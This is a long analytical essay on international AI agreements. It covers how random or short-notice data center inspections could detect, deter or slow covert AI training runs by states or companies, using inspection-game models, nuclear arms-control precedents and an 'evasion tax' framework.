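# Random inspections as a cost on covert AI training, even when they do not catch it

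## Data center inspections and what a covert training run has to protect

In a data center inspection, outside officials visit a building that houses computers to check which machines are there and what they are doing. Most of the detailed proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) include such visits. Training a powerful AI model takes a large number of specialized chips, which sit in buildings that inspectors can enter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

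Inspectors would do fairly mundane work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes them counting chips and setting up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in the building. The *Summary* of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, adds checking the chips for tampering and auditing the site's security. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if inspectors were given access, while most of the other methods they survey need years of research first.

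A state or company that wanted to break such an agreement would try to train a model without the inspectors noticing. This training is a covert run, and whoever carries it out is the evader. A compliant operator keeps the agreement but still has to let the inspectors in.

### Training runs, compute and checkpoints

Current AI models are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them. The chips process a batch of data, measure how far the model's output was from the target, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this a great many times. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, so an operator can always tell inspectors that a room full of chips is only running inference.

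Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of the kind the chips perform. The total for a run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed the run really achieves × seconds of running

Chips differ in speed, so people measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format and about twice that in a coarser 8-bit one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume the 8-bit format and half of the theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22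 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The last column of the table gives Scher and colleagues' rough judgment of how hard it would be to find a site of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | probably fairly easy |
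| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | easy |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP.

In the table, a thousand chips pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, so monthly inspections could easily miss the whole run. Occasional visits matter only for runs that last for months, which are the ones of interest here. A run might take that long because the evader wants a much bigger model or because it managed to hide only a few chips.

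Long training runs crash when chips or cables fail or software hangs, so engineers have the system save a checkpoint at intervals. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the other state the training procedure needs, and a record of how far through the data the run has got. The run can resume from it on the same chips or similar ones, so a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last save. For a very large model, a checkpoint takes up several terabytes, which fits on a handful of drives.

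A covert run is fairly portable, much more so than the chips it uses, because its accumulated progress is stored in a file. An evader who expects an inspection can save the file, stop the job and resume it later, though this delays the run.

### Declared and undeclared sites

What the evader has to hide depends on whether the chips are at a declared or an undeclared site. A declared site is a data center that its owner has reported under the agreement, so inspectors know its address and how many chips it holds. An undeclared site is one they do not know about. Wasil and colleagues similarly distinguish unauthorized training runs, which can happen inside a legal data center, from unauthorized data centers, which are themselves violations.

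At a declared site, the evader can leave the chips in place but must hide what they are doing. Inspectors could discover the run from the job on the screen, the checkpoints on the disks, the logs, the staff who know about it, or some physical traces. MIRI notes that large-scale training needs very fast connections between chips, and that patterns of power draw and network traffic may help distinguish it from innocent work. An evader who stops the job and loads something permitted removes most of the live evidence, but the logs and the staff who know about the run remain.

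Stopping the training run helps an evader much less at an undeclared site, because a hall of unregistered chips breaks the rules even when the power is off. The evader has to keep inspectors from visiting or move the hardware before they arrive.

It is hard to say how many such halls could exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million of the worldwide total to the companies that own them. A government could probably find more, since Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret buildings, partly because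 newer training methods let several smaller data centers work together as one.

### Kinds of visit

A scheduled visit happens on a date both sides know well in advance. For a random visit, inspectors draw the date by lot so that the operator cannot predict it. Inspectors announce a short-notice visit only shortly before they arrive.

A surprise inspection needs both random timing, so that an evader can't plan around the calendar, and short notice, so that it can't prepare after the visit is announced. If an inspectorate draws its dates by lot but needs two weeks to arrange visas and escorts, the evader has time to hide the evidence before each visit and can train undisturbed on all the other days. If inspectors instead arrive unannounced on the first Monday of each month, the evader already knows when to prepare.

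Usable notice is warning long enough for an evader to stop the run and clear the site. How short the warning must be to prevent this depends on what the evader has to do. An hour might be plenty for swapping one job for another on registered chips, but far too little for emptying a warehouse. A visa application or a friendly official could also give the evader usable notice, even if the inspectors don't.

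Nuclear inspectors already combine the two properties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out what it calls short notice random inspections. To make them practical, a plant's operator may send operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, for example a daily statement of the nuclear material received, in process and shipped. When inspectors arrive, they can compare what they see with figures the operator has already committed to.

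Two other arrangements that come up often are challenge inspections and resident inspectors. A challenge inspection goes to a particular place because somebody suspects a violation there, whereas routine visits go to declared sites whether or not anyone has doubts. Resident inspectors stay at a site continuously, so advance notice is hardly an issue. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give an example in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and for thirteen years inspectors there watched every truck that came out of the gate.

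### One draft agreement

The most fully worked-out text so far is probably the one by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. They wrote it as a treaty, article by article, and stress that the numbers are best guesses.

The draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over the training code and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

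The rules on hardware help enforce the ceiling. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. The limit is set at 16 because, as the table shows, someone who stays under it needs about two years to reach the ceiling.

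The draft provides for continuous verification at declared sites, so it does not depend on random visits there. The possible methods include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Random visits would matter more under a weaker agreement, where governments refused to host permanent inspectors or there were too many sites to staff.

For suspected sites there are challenge inspections, on these terms:

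- The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, has to approve each one by consensus.
- The host country must then give access within 24 hours. In the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
- Inspectors may make at most 20 such visits a year in any one country.

The consensus rule looks like the weak point. With two members on the Council, either can block an inspection of its own territory. Even if it allows the visit, it learns of the suspicion when the request reaches the Council, before the 24 hours start. The search at the gate should stop an evader from driving the chips away, but it doesn't stop anyone from halting a job. Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise a related worry from arms control history, that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. They propose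 having unusual computing activity trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### The New START precedent

A cap of 20 visits a year is in line with what nuclear powers have accepted from each other. New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, ten of the 18 were short-notice visits to bases with deployed launchers, where inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads.

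Both countries used these rights heavily while they lasted. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* gives a total of 328 inspections since February 2011, four of them in 2020. The other 324 equal nine years of full quotas on both sides, so the two countries seem to have used nearly every inspection they were allowed before 2020.

Both sides paused the visits in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. By then each country had made only two of its 18 visits for the year, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The visits never resumed. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* reports that Russia withdrew its cooperation with inspections in August 2022 in protest at American support for Ukraine. In February 2023, with the total still at 328, Russia announced that it was suspending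 the treaty. The precedent shows that rivals can let each other's inspectors onto their most sensitive bases year after year, but also that either of them can end the practice at will.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement limits the size of AI training runs, and no international inspector has the right to enter a data center to look for them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft is missing.

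The United States and China have much less in place. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passages from the two governments' announcements reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) don't mention inspections. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The research is only somewhat further along than the diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a late November paper by American, Chinese and other authors, describes verification methods of varying maturity that still need research and testing.

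All claims about AI inspections are forecasts, and experience with nuclear inspections applies only in part. A missile is still in its silo an hour after inspectors announce a visit, while a training job can be stopped within minutes and restarted the next day. The usual argument for inspections is that they catch or deter violators, but a visit to an evader who has cleaned up in time does not seem to do either.

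Suppose inspectors visit a site during a covert training run, but the evader has hidden the run so well that they find nothing. Has the visit achieved anything?

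## The standard view: inspections work by catching or deterring

On the standard view, inspections have detection value when they catch violations and deterrence value when they keep violations from being attempted. By this view, a visit that fails to find an evader's covert training run achieves nothing, because the evader was neither deterred nor caught.

Nuclear inspections have the same two aims. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rules, which give the objectives as the timely detection of diverted nuclear material and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The IAEA claims that inspections also reassure other states. Distrust between states can motivate them to seek a bomb, and a clean inspection record reduces that distrust. But reassurance is harmful when an evader passes the inspection, because other governments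 then trust it when they shouldn't.

Papers on AI verification generally define it in terms of detecting violations. Scher and Thiergart write that verification mechanisms give one party more confidence in another, "typically by detecting violations". Wasil and colleagues count something as a verification method only if it could directly detect non-compliance, and they want reliable warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For Koopmanschap and Barten, verification succeeds only if no monitored facility violates the agreement and no chips above the threshold stay hidden. By that standard, verification fails equally whether a covert run finishes on time or a year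 late.

The usual argument for random timing is also that it aids detection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends short-notice, randomly timed inspections because they are efficient and prevent cover-ups.

This view is reasonable because preventing a dangerous training run is far better than slowing it down, and the mathematics of inspections suggests that fairly few visits can be enough to catch or deter one.

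### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model with two players, an inspector who checks whether a rule is being followed and an inspectee who might gain by breaking it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the inspectee to comply, on the assumption that any violation is a strategic choice. It dates the first applications to arms control to 1961, when they dealt with inspecting a ban on nuclear tests. After 1968 most of the work concerned accounting for nuclear material, and from 1985 it turned to broader treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

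In the simplest version, each player makes one choice without knowing the other's. Suppose each month an inspector either visits a data center or stays away, and the operator either complies or carries out a covert training run. For now, assume a visit always catches a covert run. The payoffs here are invented for illustration, with the inspector's listed first.

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
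|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −1, −9 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 3 |

The inspector loses 1 for each visit. If a covert run escapes notice, the inspector loses 10 and the operator gains 3. If the inspector catches the run, the operator suffers a penalty of 9, and the inspector loses only the 1 for the visit because the run stops before it does any harm.

Neither player can settle on a fixed choice. If the operator always complied, the inspector would save money by staying away. The operator would then do better to cheat, which would bring the inspector back and make the operator comply again. Both sides therefore randomize, as von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games*. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and here it has to be a pair of probabilities, one of inspecting and one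 of cheating.

To find the inspector's probability, call the chance of a visit v and work out what cheating is worth to the operator:

3 × (1 − v) − 9 × v = 3 − 12v

Complying gives the operator a payoff of 0. The operator would always cheat if v were below 1/4 and always comply if v were above it, so equilibrium requires v = 1/4. The operator's probability of cheating, c, follows from the inspector's payoffs in the same way. The inspector loses 1 by visiting, whatever the operator does, and loses 10c on average by staying away. These losses are equal when c = 1/10. In equilibrium, then, the inspector visits in a quarter of the months and the operator cheats in a tenth of them.

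The inspector can do better by publicly committing to a visit rate. If it announces a 26% chance of a visit each month and the operator believes it, cheating is worth 3 − 12 × 0.26 = −0.12 to the operator, so the operator always complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.26. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and von Stengel traces it to work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. An agreement can provide roughly this commitment by fixing the number of visits and drawing the dates by lottery.

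Deterrence also depends on whether the operator can count the visits. Von Stengel studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to use over a longer period, and an operator that sees each one. In an example with twelve months, one visit and a penalty as large as the reward, the inspector following von Stengel's formula uses the visit in the first month with probability 1/13, in the second with probability 1/12 if it is still available, and so on up to 1/3 in the eleventh. Even against this schedule, an operator that plans a single violation can expect 11/13 of the reward, because it can cheat safely once the visit is over. A small annual quota therefore deters rather little on its own, however well inspectors choose the dates.

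Ticket inspection is a more everyday application. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that a transit company should check passengers at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 and a fine of 60 call for checking one passenger in twenty. Munich's figures roughly fit the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before they can check anyone, which gives the dodgers usable notice.

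### When cheating pays

The threshold of 1/4 in the example is a case of a general rule. Let G be what the evader gains from a covert run that nobody catches, F the penalty if inspectors do catch it, and p the chance that they catch it. If complying is worth 0, cheating is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × F

This is positive when G is greater than p × (G + F). So cheating pays only if

p < G / (G + F)

With G = 3 and F = 9, the threshold is 3/12, as before. The required chance of detection depends only on how large the penalty is compared with the gain:

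| Penalty compared with gain | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 3 times the gain | 25% |
| equal to the gain | 50% |
| a quarter of the gain | 80% |
| a nineteenth of the gain | 95% |

When the penalty is heavy, inspectors can deter violations even if they would miss most of them. This is probably the best argument for the standard view, because it means that an inspectorate can be useful without being very good, even if it never catches anyone.

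Here p is the chance of a catch, which can be much lower than the chance of a visit. If a visit to a guilty site finds the violation only half the time, inspectors have to visit twice as often to keep p the same as if every visit found it. With better equipment, fewer visits are enough. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, lists a similar result among several paradoxes of information: the better a verification technology is, the less often countries use it.

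Covert AI training is harder to deter than fare dodging because G could be enormous. A government that expects a decisive military or economic lead from a powerful model may not be deterred by any penalty other countries would actually impose, which puts it near the bottom of the table. F is also uncertain, since it depends on other governments agreeing to act. Refusing to admit inspectors may not be an easy way to avoid a penalty, though. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, and that others could presume it signals something worse, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

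### Detection in time

The penalty wipes out the benefit of the covert run only if inspectors find the run early enough. Once training has finished, the evader has a file of model weights that it can copy and use even if its chips are seized.

The IAEA deals with this by setting timeliness goals for its nuclear inspections. According to Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, meeting them requires being able to detect a diversion of material within the minimum time needed to make a weapon. The agency can't afford to meet the goals at every facility, and Roberts finds little evidence that it has prevented a diversion in time. That record is hard to interpret, because a state that decided against diverting material for fear of inspectors would leave no evidence either.

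A game in Avenhaus measures the value of timing. The violator's gain grows steadily until the violation is detected. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to detect it, and the inspector can make one extra visit before then. The example assumes that this visit is also perfect and that there are no false alarms. If the violator can see the visit and react to it, the inspector's best date is the middle of the year. The violator then has six months before detection whether it starts in January or just after the visit. If the violator must choose its starting date without seeing when the visit happens, the inspector does best to draw a date at random from roughly the first seven and a half months. The violator can then expect only about 4.4 months before detection. Making the visit unobservable therefore cuts the violator's expected time by about a quarter without adding visits.

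For AI, the time inspectors have to find a secret program probably shrinks as an agreement gets older. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs twelve months to catch up. If it resumes after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries keep installing chips and a later program has more of them to use. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a secret program is therefore quick enough at the start but too slow a year later. In Gan's example, the rate at which inspectors would need to make findings doubles over the two years, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries are willing to pay.

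Gan's payoffs also fit the rule above. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, which gives a threshold of 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, but they show a limit of deterrence. An inspectorate that just meets the 32% threshold removes the expected gain from cheating, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. A country discovered after the window has closed still receives the full 3.2.

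### Finding one site among 235,000

The hardest case for inspectors might be a training run spread over many sites, each too small to attract attention. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) works out how many visits it would take to have a high chance of detecting such a run in the United States.

The evader in this example hides clusters of 16 H100-equivalents inside ordinary commercial and industrial buildings. It picks buildings that use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, so that the extra load doesn't stand out. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites are large enough. The evader needs clusters at about 131 of them to reach 10^26 FLOP within two years. Inspectors know the size of the clusters but not where they are, so they pick buildings at random and never visit the same one twice.

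With 2,649 visits a year, they make about 5,300 visits in two years. The arithmetic goes as follows:

- share of possible hosts visited: 5,300 / 235,000 ≈ 2.26%
- chance that inspectors miss one particular cluster: 1 − 0.0226 ≈ 97.7%
- chance that they miss all 131: (1 − 0.0226)^131 ≈ 5%
- chance that they find at least one: about 95%

Inspectors are unlikely to find any given cluster, but the evader needs all 131 to go undetected, and inspectors would find about three on average. For comparison, the American workplace safety regulator carries out around 30,000 inspections a year.

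Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that a physical inspection of a single site can yield evidence of the wider operation. Rahman also notes that some newer training methods can continue after losing whole groups of chips, so finding one site wouldn't necessarily stop a covert training run at once.

The number of visits required depends heavily on the assumptions. Parshall estimates that inspectors would need 6,748 visits a year if they don't know the size of the clusters. A smaller run of 10^25 FLOP is harder to catch because it needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of detecting it. Raising the detection target has a smaller effect. For the 131-site run, going from 95% to 99% takes about 4,060 visits a year.

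All these figures assume that a visit to a guilty building always finds the cluster. Parshall relaxes this in an appendix with the formula

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

Here N is the number of possible hosts, S the number of guilty ones, g the desired chance of at least one find, and d the chance that inspectors catch a guilty host when they visit it. Halving d doubles the number of visits needed, so at d = 0.5 inspectors need 5,297 a year. At d = 0.1 they need about 26,500, close to the workplace regulator's total inspections per year.

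Parshall has no measurement of d, and the evader has a strong incentive to lower it. A visit could fail because the evader has switched the machines off, moved them or disguised them as ordinary servers, or because the inspectors overlook them. The formula also treats repeat visits as independent chances, but a cluster that is well hidden on the first visit is likely to be well hidden on the second, and one that is perfectly hidden will not be found however many visits there are.

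The assumption seems most reasonable for the undeclared hardware that Parshall considers, since unregistered chips are a violation even when they are switched off. At a declared data center, an evader with enough notice can switch to a permitted job, so d could be far lower. As d approaches zero, so does p, and visits stop catching or deterring evaders.

### What an uncaught evader loses in the model

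In the first example, an operator who cheated while the inspector stayed away received 3. The standard treatment also gives the operator 3 if the inspector comes but fails to find the run. In Avenhaus's arms control game, a state whose violation goes undetected receives the same payoff whether or not inspectors looked for it. Von Stengel lets the violator keep the reward from a successful violation even if inspectors catch a later one. In Gan's model, a secret advance yields the same payoff whether the other country finds it too late or never finds it.

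The basic model therefore assumes that an evader who escapes has lost nothing. This assumption is built into the payoffs, so analyzing the game can't show whether it is true. It is nearly true for a fare dodger, who only has to sit quietly while the inspector walks past, and it may also be reasonable for other violations that take only a moment. But a training run lasts for months, and the evader has to keep it both running and hidden throughout, so the assumption needs testing.

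The standard view leaves out the effect of inspections on a covert run that they miss. This effect is easy to confuse with deterrence because neither requires a catch. Suppose ten companies would each start a covert run if there were no inspections. Inspections deter seven, catch two, and miss one. The seven abandoned runs are the deterrence value and the two catches are the detection value. The tenth company wasn't deterred, so whatever it spends on hiding can't count as deterrence. The standard view therefore puts the effect of inspections on that company at zero, which is too low if its precautions set its training back by months. The prospect of such a delay might also have helped deter some of the seven, and for them it does count as deterrence.

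## The cost of evasion as a benefit distinct from detection

An evader who fears inspectors takes precautions, and these can slow a covert run even if the inspectors never find it. The evasion tax is the share of useful training compute that an uncaught evader loses in this way:

evasion tax = 1 − (useful compute with precautions / useful compute without them)

The formula compares how much training the same evader could do with and without inspections, using the same chips over the same period. Suppose an evader has 1,000 chips for 100 days. It stops the run for ten days because it expects visits, and on the other 90 days it keeps a tenth of the chips on a permitted job as cover. It gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the training it could have done without inspections, so the tax is 19%. If it keeps losing time at that rate, the full run takes 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23 times as long, or about 123 days.

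The word "useful" is there because some precautions keep every chip busy but make the training less efficient. For example, if disguising a run doubles the operations needed to reach the same model quality, the tax is 50%.

The money and staff time spent on evasion matter only to the extent that they reduce training. If an evader spends a tenth of its budget on false walls and bribes, this slows the run if it could otherwise have bought more chips, but not if it already had every chip it could get. Covert training budgets are large in any case. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the cost of secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, at about $441 million under the limits in the MIRI team's draft agreement, and the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at several billion dollars.

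### Telling the tax apart from other losses

An agreement on AI training can impose losses on several kinds of people, and only one of these losses is the evasion tax.

| Effect | Who bears it | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | an evader whom inspectors catch | the run, plus any penalty |
| Deterrence | a would-be evader who never starts | the gain it hoped for |
| Denial of chips | anyone who can't get the hardware | the compute those chips would have provided |
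| Burden of inspection | compliant operators | time, money and some permitted uses |
| Evasion tax | an evader who starts and escapes notice | part of what its chips could have done |

Chip denial is easy to confuse with the evasion tax because both make covert training harder and slower. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) concedes that export controls can't completely block the spread of weapons, but defends them because they make weapon programs harder and more expensive, and so "can buy valuable time". Denial leaves an evader with fewer chips, whereas the evasion tax leaves it with less training from the chips it has. If an evader wanted 1,000 chips and could only get 500, denial has halved its compute. If precautions then use up 20% of what the 500 chips could do, it ends up with 40% of the compute it wanted.

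In a doubtful case, one can ask whether the loss would disappear if inspections ended but all the other rules stayed in force. For example, an evader might split its chips into many small clusters, and the slow connections between them would delay training. That delay is due to inspections if the evader would otherwise have kept the chips together, but not if it could only find small buildings.

The burden on compliant operators counts against the agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that badly set limits could make inference less efficient. Limits on the connections between chips might also force operators to block image generation and other uses that move a lot of data. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which states don't trust the monitoring and switch off or disconnect their chips for rival inspectors to check. They would then lose the income from inference. If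 inspectors stop all the jobs in a building for a day, an evader there loses a day of training. That loss is not part of the tax, because it doesn't come from any precaution and an honest operator loses the same day.

### The argument in four premises

The case for counting the tax as a benefit of inspections goes like this:

1. An evader fears what will happen if inspectors find the run.
2. It therefore takes precautions, which use up compute, money or staff time.
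3. This loss slows the project.
4. The other parties to the agreement are better off if the project is slower.

If all four are true, inspections achieve something even against an evader they never catch. Each can fail, though.

A powerful state might not fear being caught. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, recalls that during the treaty debates of the 1970s and 1980s, many analysts believed the United States would do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. An evader that expects no response has little reason to hide its training run. Inspections then impose little evasion cost but should find the run, though detection may be worth little if nobody acts on it. An evader that doesn't fear punishment may still fear discovery,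 because rivals that learn of a secret project may restart their own, and the evader would then lose the lead it was cheating to get.

Some hiding costs almost nothing. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman 1958), a Columbia University study of whether inspectors could enforce a ban on major weapons, mentions a small weapons workshop in the middle of a leather tannery, which smelled so bad that the inspecting officers would not think of going in. The book's study of secret production, which includes this example, also reports that British searchers in Palestine found at most 1% of the arms that the Jewish underground made or smuggled in. Other secrecy is expensive but would exist without inspectors. Melman notes that firms commonly keep workers from knowing what the parts they make are for, and an AI company will guard its training methods from competitors with or without a treaty, so the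 tax includes only the extra secrecy that inspections make necessary.

How much evasion burdens an operator has to be measured. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that "Hiding is not free" for an operator evading a power meter, and that what matters is whether the operator can hide without giving up much. That seems difficult for an AI training run, because the hardware that has to stay hidden is also the hardware doing the work, and it has to work for months.

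An evader that loses 20% of its compute can still finish on time if it has 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many chips, but it has to hide the extra chips too. In Parshall's example of a run spread over 131 small clusters, this would raise the number of clusters to 164. With the same program of visits, the chance that inspectors miss every cluster then falls from about 5% to about 2.4%. The argument is harder to make for a project that is waiting for something other than compute. If the engineers need another two weeks to fix their data, stopping the chips for those two weeks does not delay the project.

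A dangerous model that arrives a year late may be just as dangerous, and the Office of Technology Assessment's case for delay depends on "broader nonproliferation efforts" that use the extra time. Governments that do nothing with an extra six months still gain six months of safety, but no more. A delay can achieve more when the evader has a deadline. Melman assumed that a secret missile program would have to finish within about two years to be strategically meaningful. If evasion took up 20% of the program's effort, 24 months of work would take 30. For a covert AI project, the deadline might be the date when rivals would reach the same capability openly, or the date when an agreement is due to expire.

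### An inspector who cannot see

Suppose inspectors cannot recognize a training run even when standing next to it, so their chance of catching one is zero. If the evader knows this, it keeps training during their visits and loses no compute. But if it wrongly believes the inspectors are excellent, it stops the job before each visit, wipes the logs and sends the engineers home, and it loses compute every time.

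| | Evader thinks the inspectors are sharp | Evader thinks they are blind |
|---|---|---|
| They are sharp | tax, and some chance of a catch | no tax, and a likely catch |
| They are blind | tax, and no catch | no tax, and no catch |

The burden that random inspections place on an evader depends on how likely the evader thinks detection is. Inspections can impose this burden even if they never catch the evader, or are unable to.

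It would be unwise to build an inspectorate on this, because an evader has many opportunities to learn how good the inspectors are. Its experts will probably examine the inspectors' equipment before letting it into the building. It might leave some chips running by mistake during a visit and find that nobody notices. An inspector might reveal how little they can detect. Once the evader knows that the inspectors can't detect its training, inspections no longer impose a burden on it, and they have no detection value either. Inspectors probably need to be fairly competent to keep up that appearance over a run that lasts many months.

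Fear of being caught is also not quite enough to make an evader spend money on precautions. If the evader thought that inspectors would find the run whatever it did, it would either give up or go ahead without hiding, and in both cases it would spend nothing on evasion. An evader only pays for precautions that it expects to make a difference, which limits how much it will spend.

### A ceiling on what the evader will spend

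The formulas below don't come from a source, but the idea behind them is familiar to economists. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) studies offenders who can pay to lower their chance of being caught and fined. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarizes Malik's model as one in which the probability of detection rises with the regulator's monitoring and falls with the offender's avoidance.

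Let p0 be the chance of detection if the evader takes no precautions, p1 the chance if it does, and L the total loss if inspectors find the run. In the notation of the inspection game, L = G + F, because the evader forfeits the gain G and also suffers the penalty F. Let c be the cost of the precautions, which the evader pays whether or not they work. Then:

- expected loss without precautions: p0 × L
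- expected loss with precautions: p1 × L + c

The precautions are worth taking only if they don't increase the expected loss, so

c ≤ (p0 − p1) × L

Suppose precautions cut the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.2, and detection would cost the evader $10 billion. The evader will then spend at most 0.4 × $10 billion = $4 billion on precautions.

This assumes that the evader would go ahead with the run either way. If it could comply instead, it also won't spend so much on hiding that cheating stops being worthwhile. Cheating with precautions is worth G − p1 × L − c, so c must also stay below G − p1 × L. If the $10 billion consists of a $5 billion gain and a $5 billion penalty, this limit is $5 billion − $2 billion = $3 billion, which is stricter than the $4 billion limit. The $4 billion limit determines the maximum spending only when the gain is at least $6 billion, which is enough for the evader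 to have cheated even without precautions.

The ceiling is a poor guide to what an evader will actually spend, because the evader will choose the cheapest precautions that work. If $50 million is enough to lower the chance of detection to 0.2, it will spend only $50 million to get there. Lowering the chance further, to 0.15, would be worth up to 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million, so the evader should buy any measure that achieves this for less. In most cases, the price of concealment therefore matters far more than the ceiling. The ceiling is mainly useful for identifying when the tax must be small, which is when discovery wouldn't cost the evader much or when precautions barely change the odds of detection.

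One reason a real evader may spend more than the ceiling is misjudgment. If it believes that p0 is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, it may spend up to $7 billion on precautions that are worth $4 billion. Secret projects seem quite prone to this, since few people know enough to correct the estimate, and those who do can't ask outsiders. An evader can also err in the other direction, in which case it pays less tax but runs a greater risk of discovery than it thinks.

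The other reason is caution. The formula assumes that the evader cares only about expected losses, so that a 10% chance of losing $10 billion is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. A government that regards discovery as a catastrophe would pay more than $1 billion to avoid that risk. The official in charge might also overspend, because their career or freedom depends on the secret and the precautions use the state's compute, not their own resources. Such an official might stop a run for a week because of a rumor. An inspectorate could not plan on either kind of overspending.

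Malik finds that because offenders spend money on avoidance, it isn't necessarily best to set fines as high as possible. Avoidance is a cost to society in that setting, since nobody benefits when a polluter pays to disguise a leak. The argument for the tax differs because the parties to an AI agreement do benefit when an evader spends resources on hiding. They would rather those resources went into almost anything other than the model.

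### What the cost does to deterrence

An evader that knows about the tax in advance has less reason to start. Without precautions, cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below G / (G + F). If the evader also has to spend c on precautions, cheating is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × F − c

and this is positive only if

p < (G − c) / (G + F)

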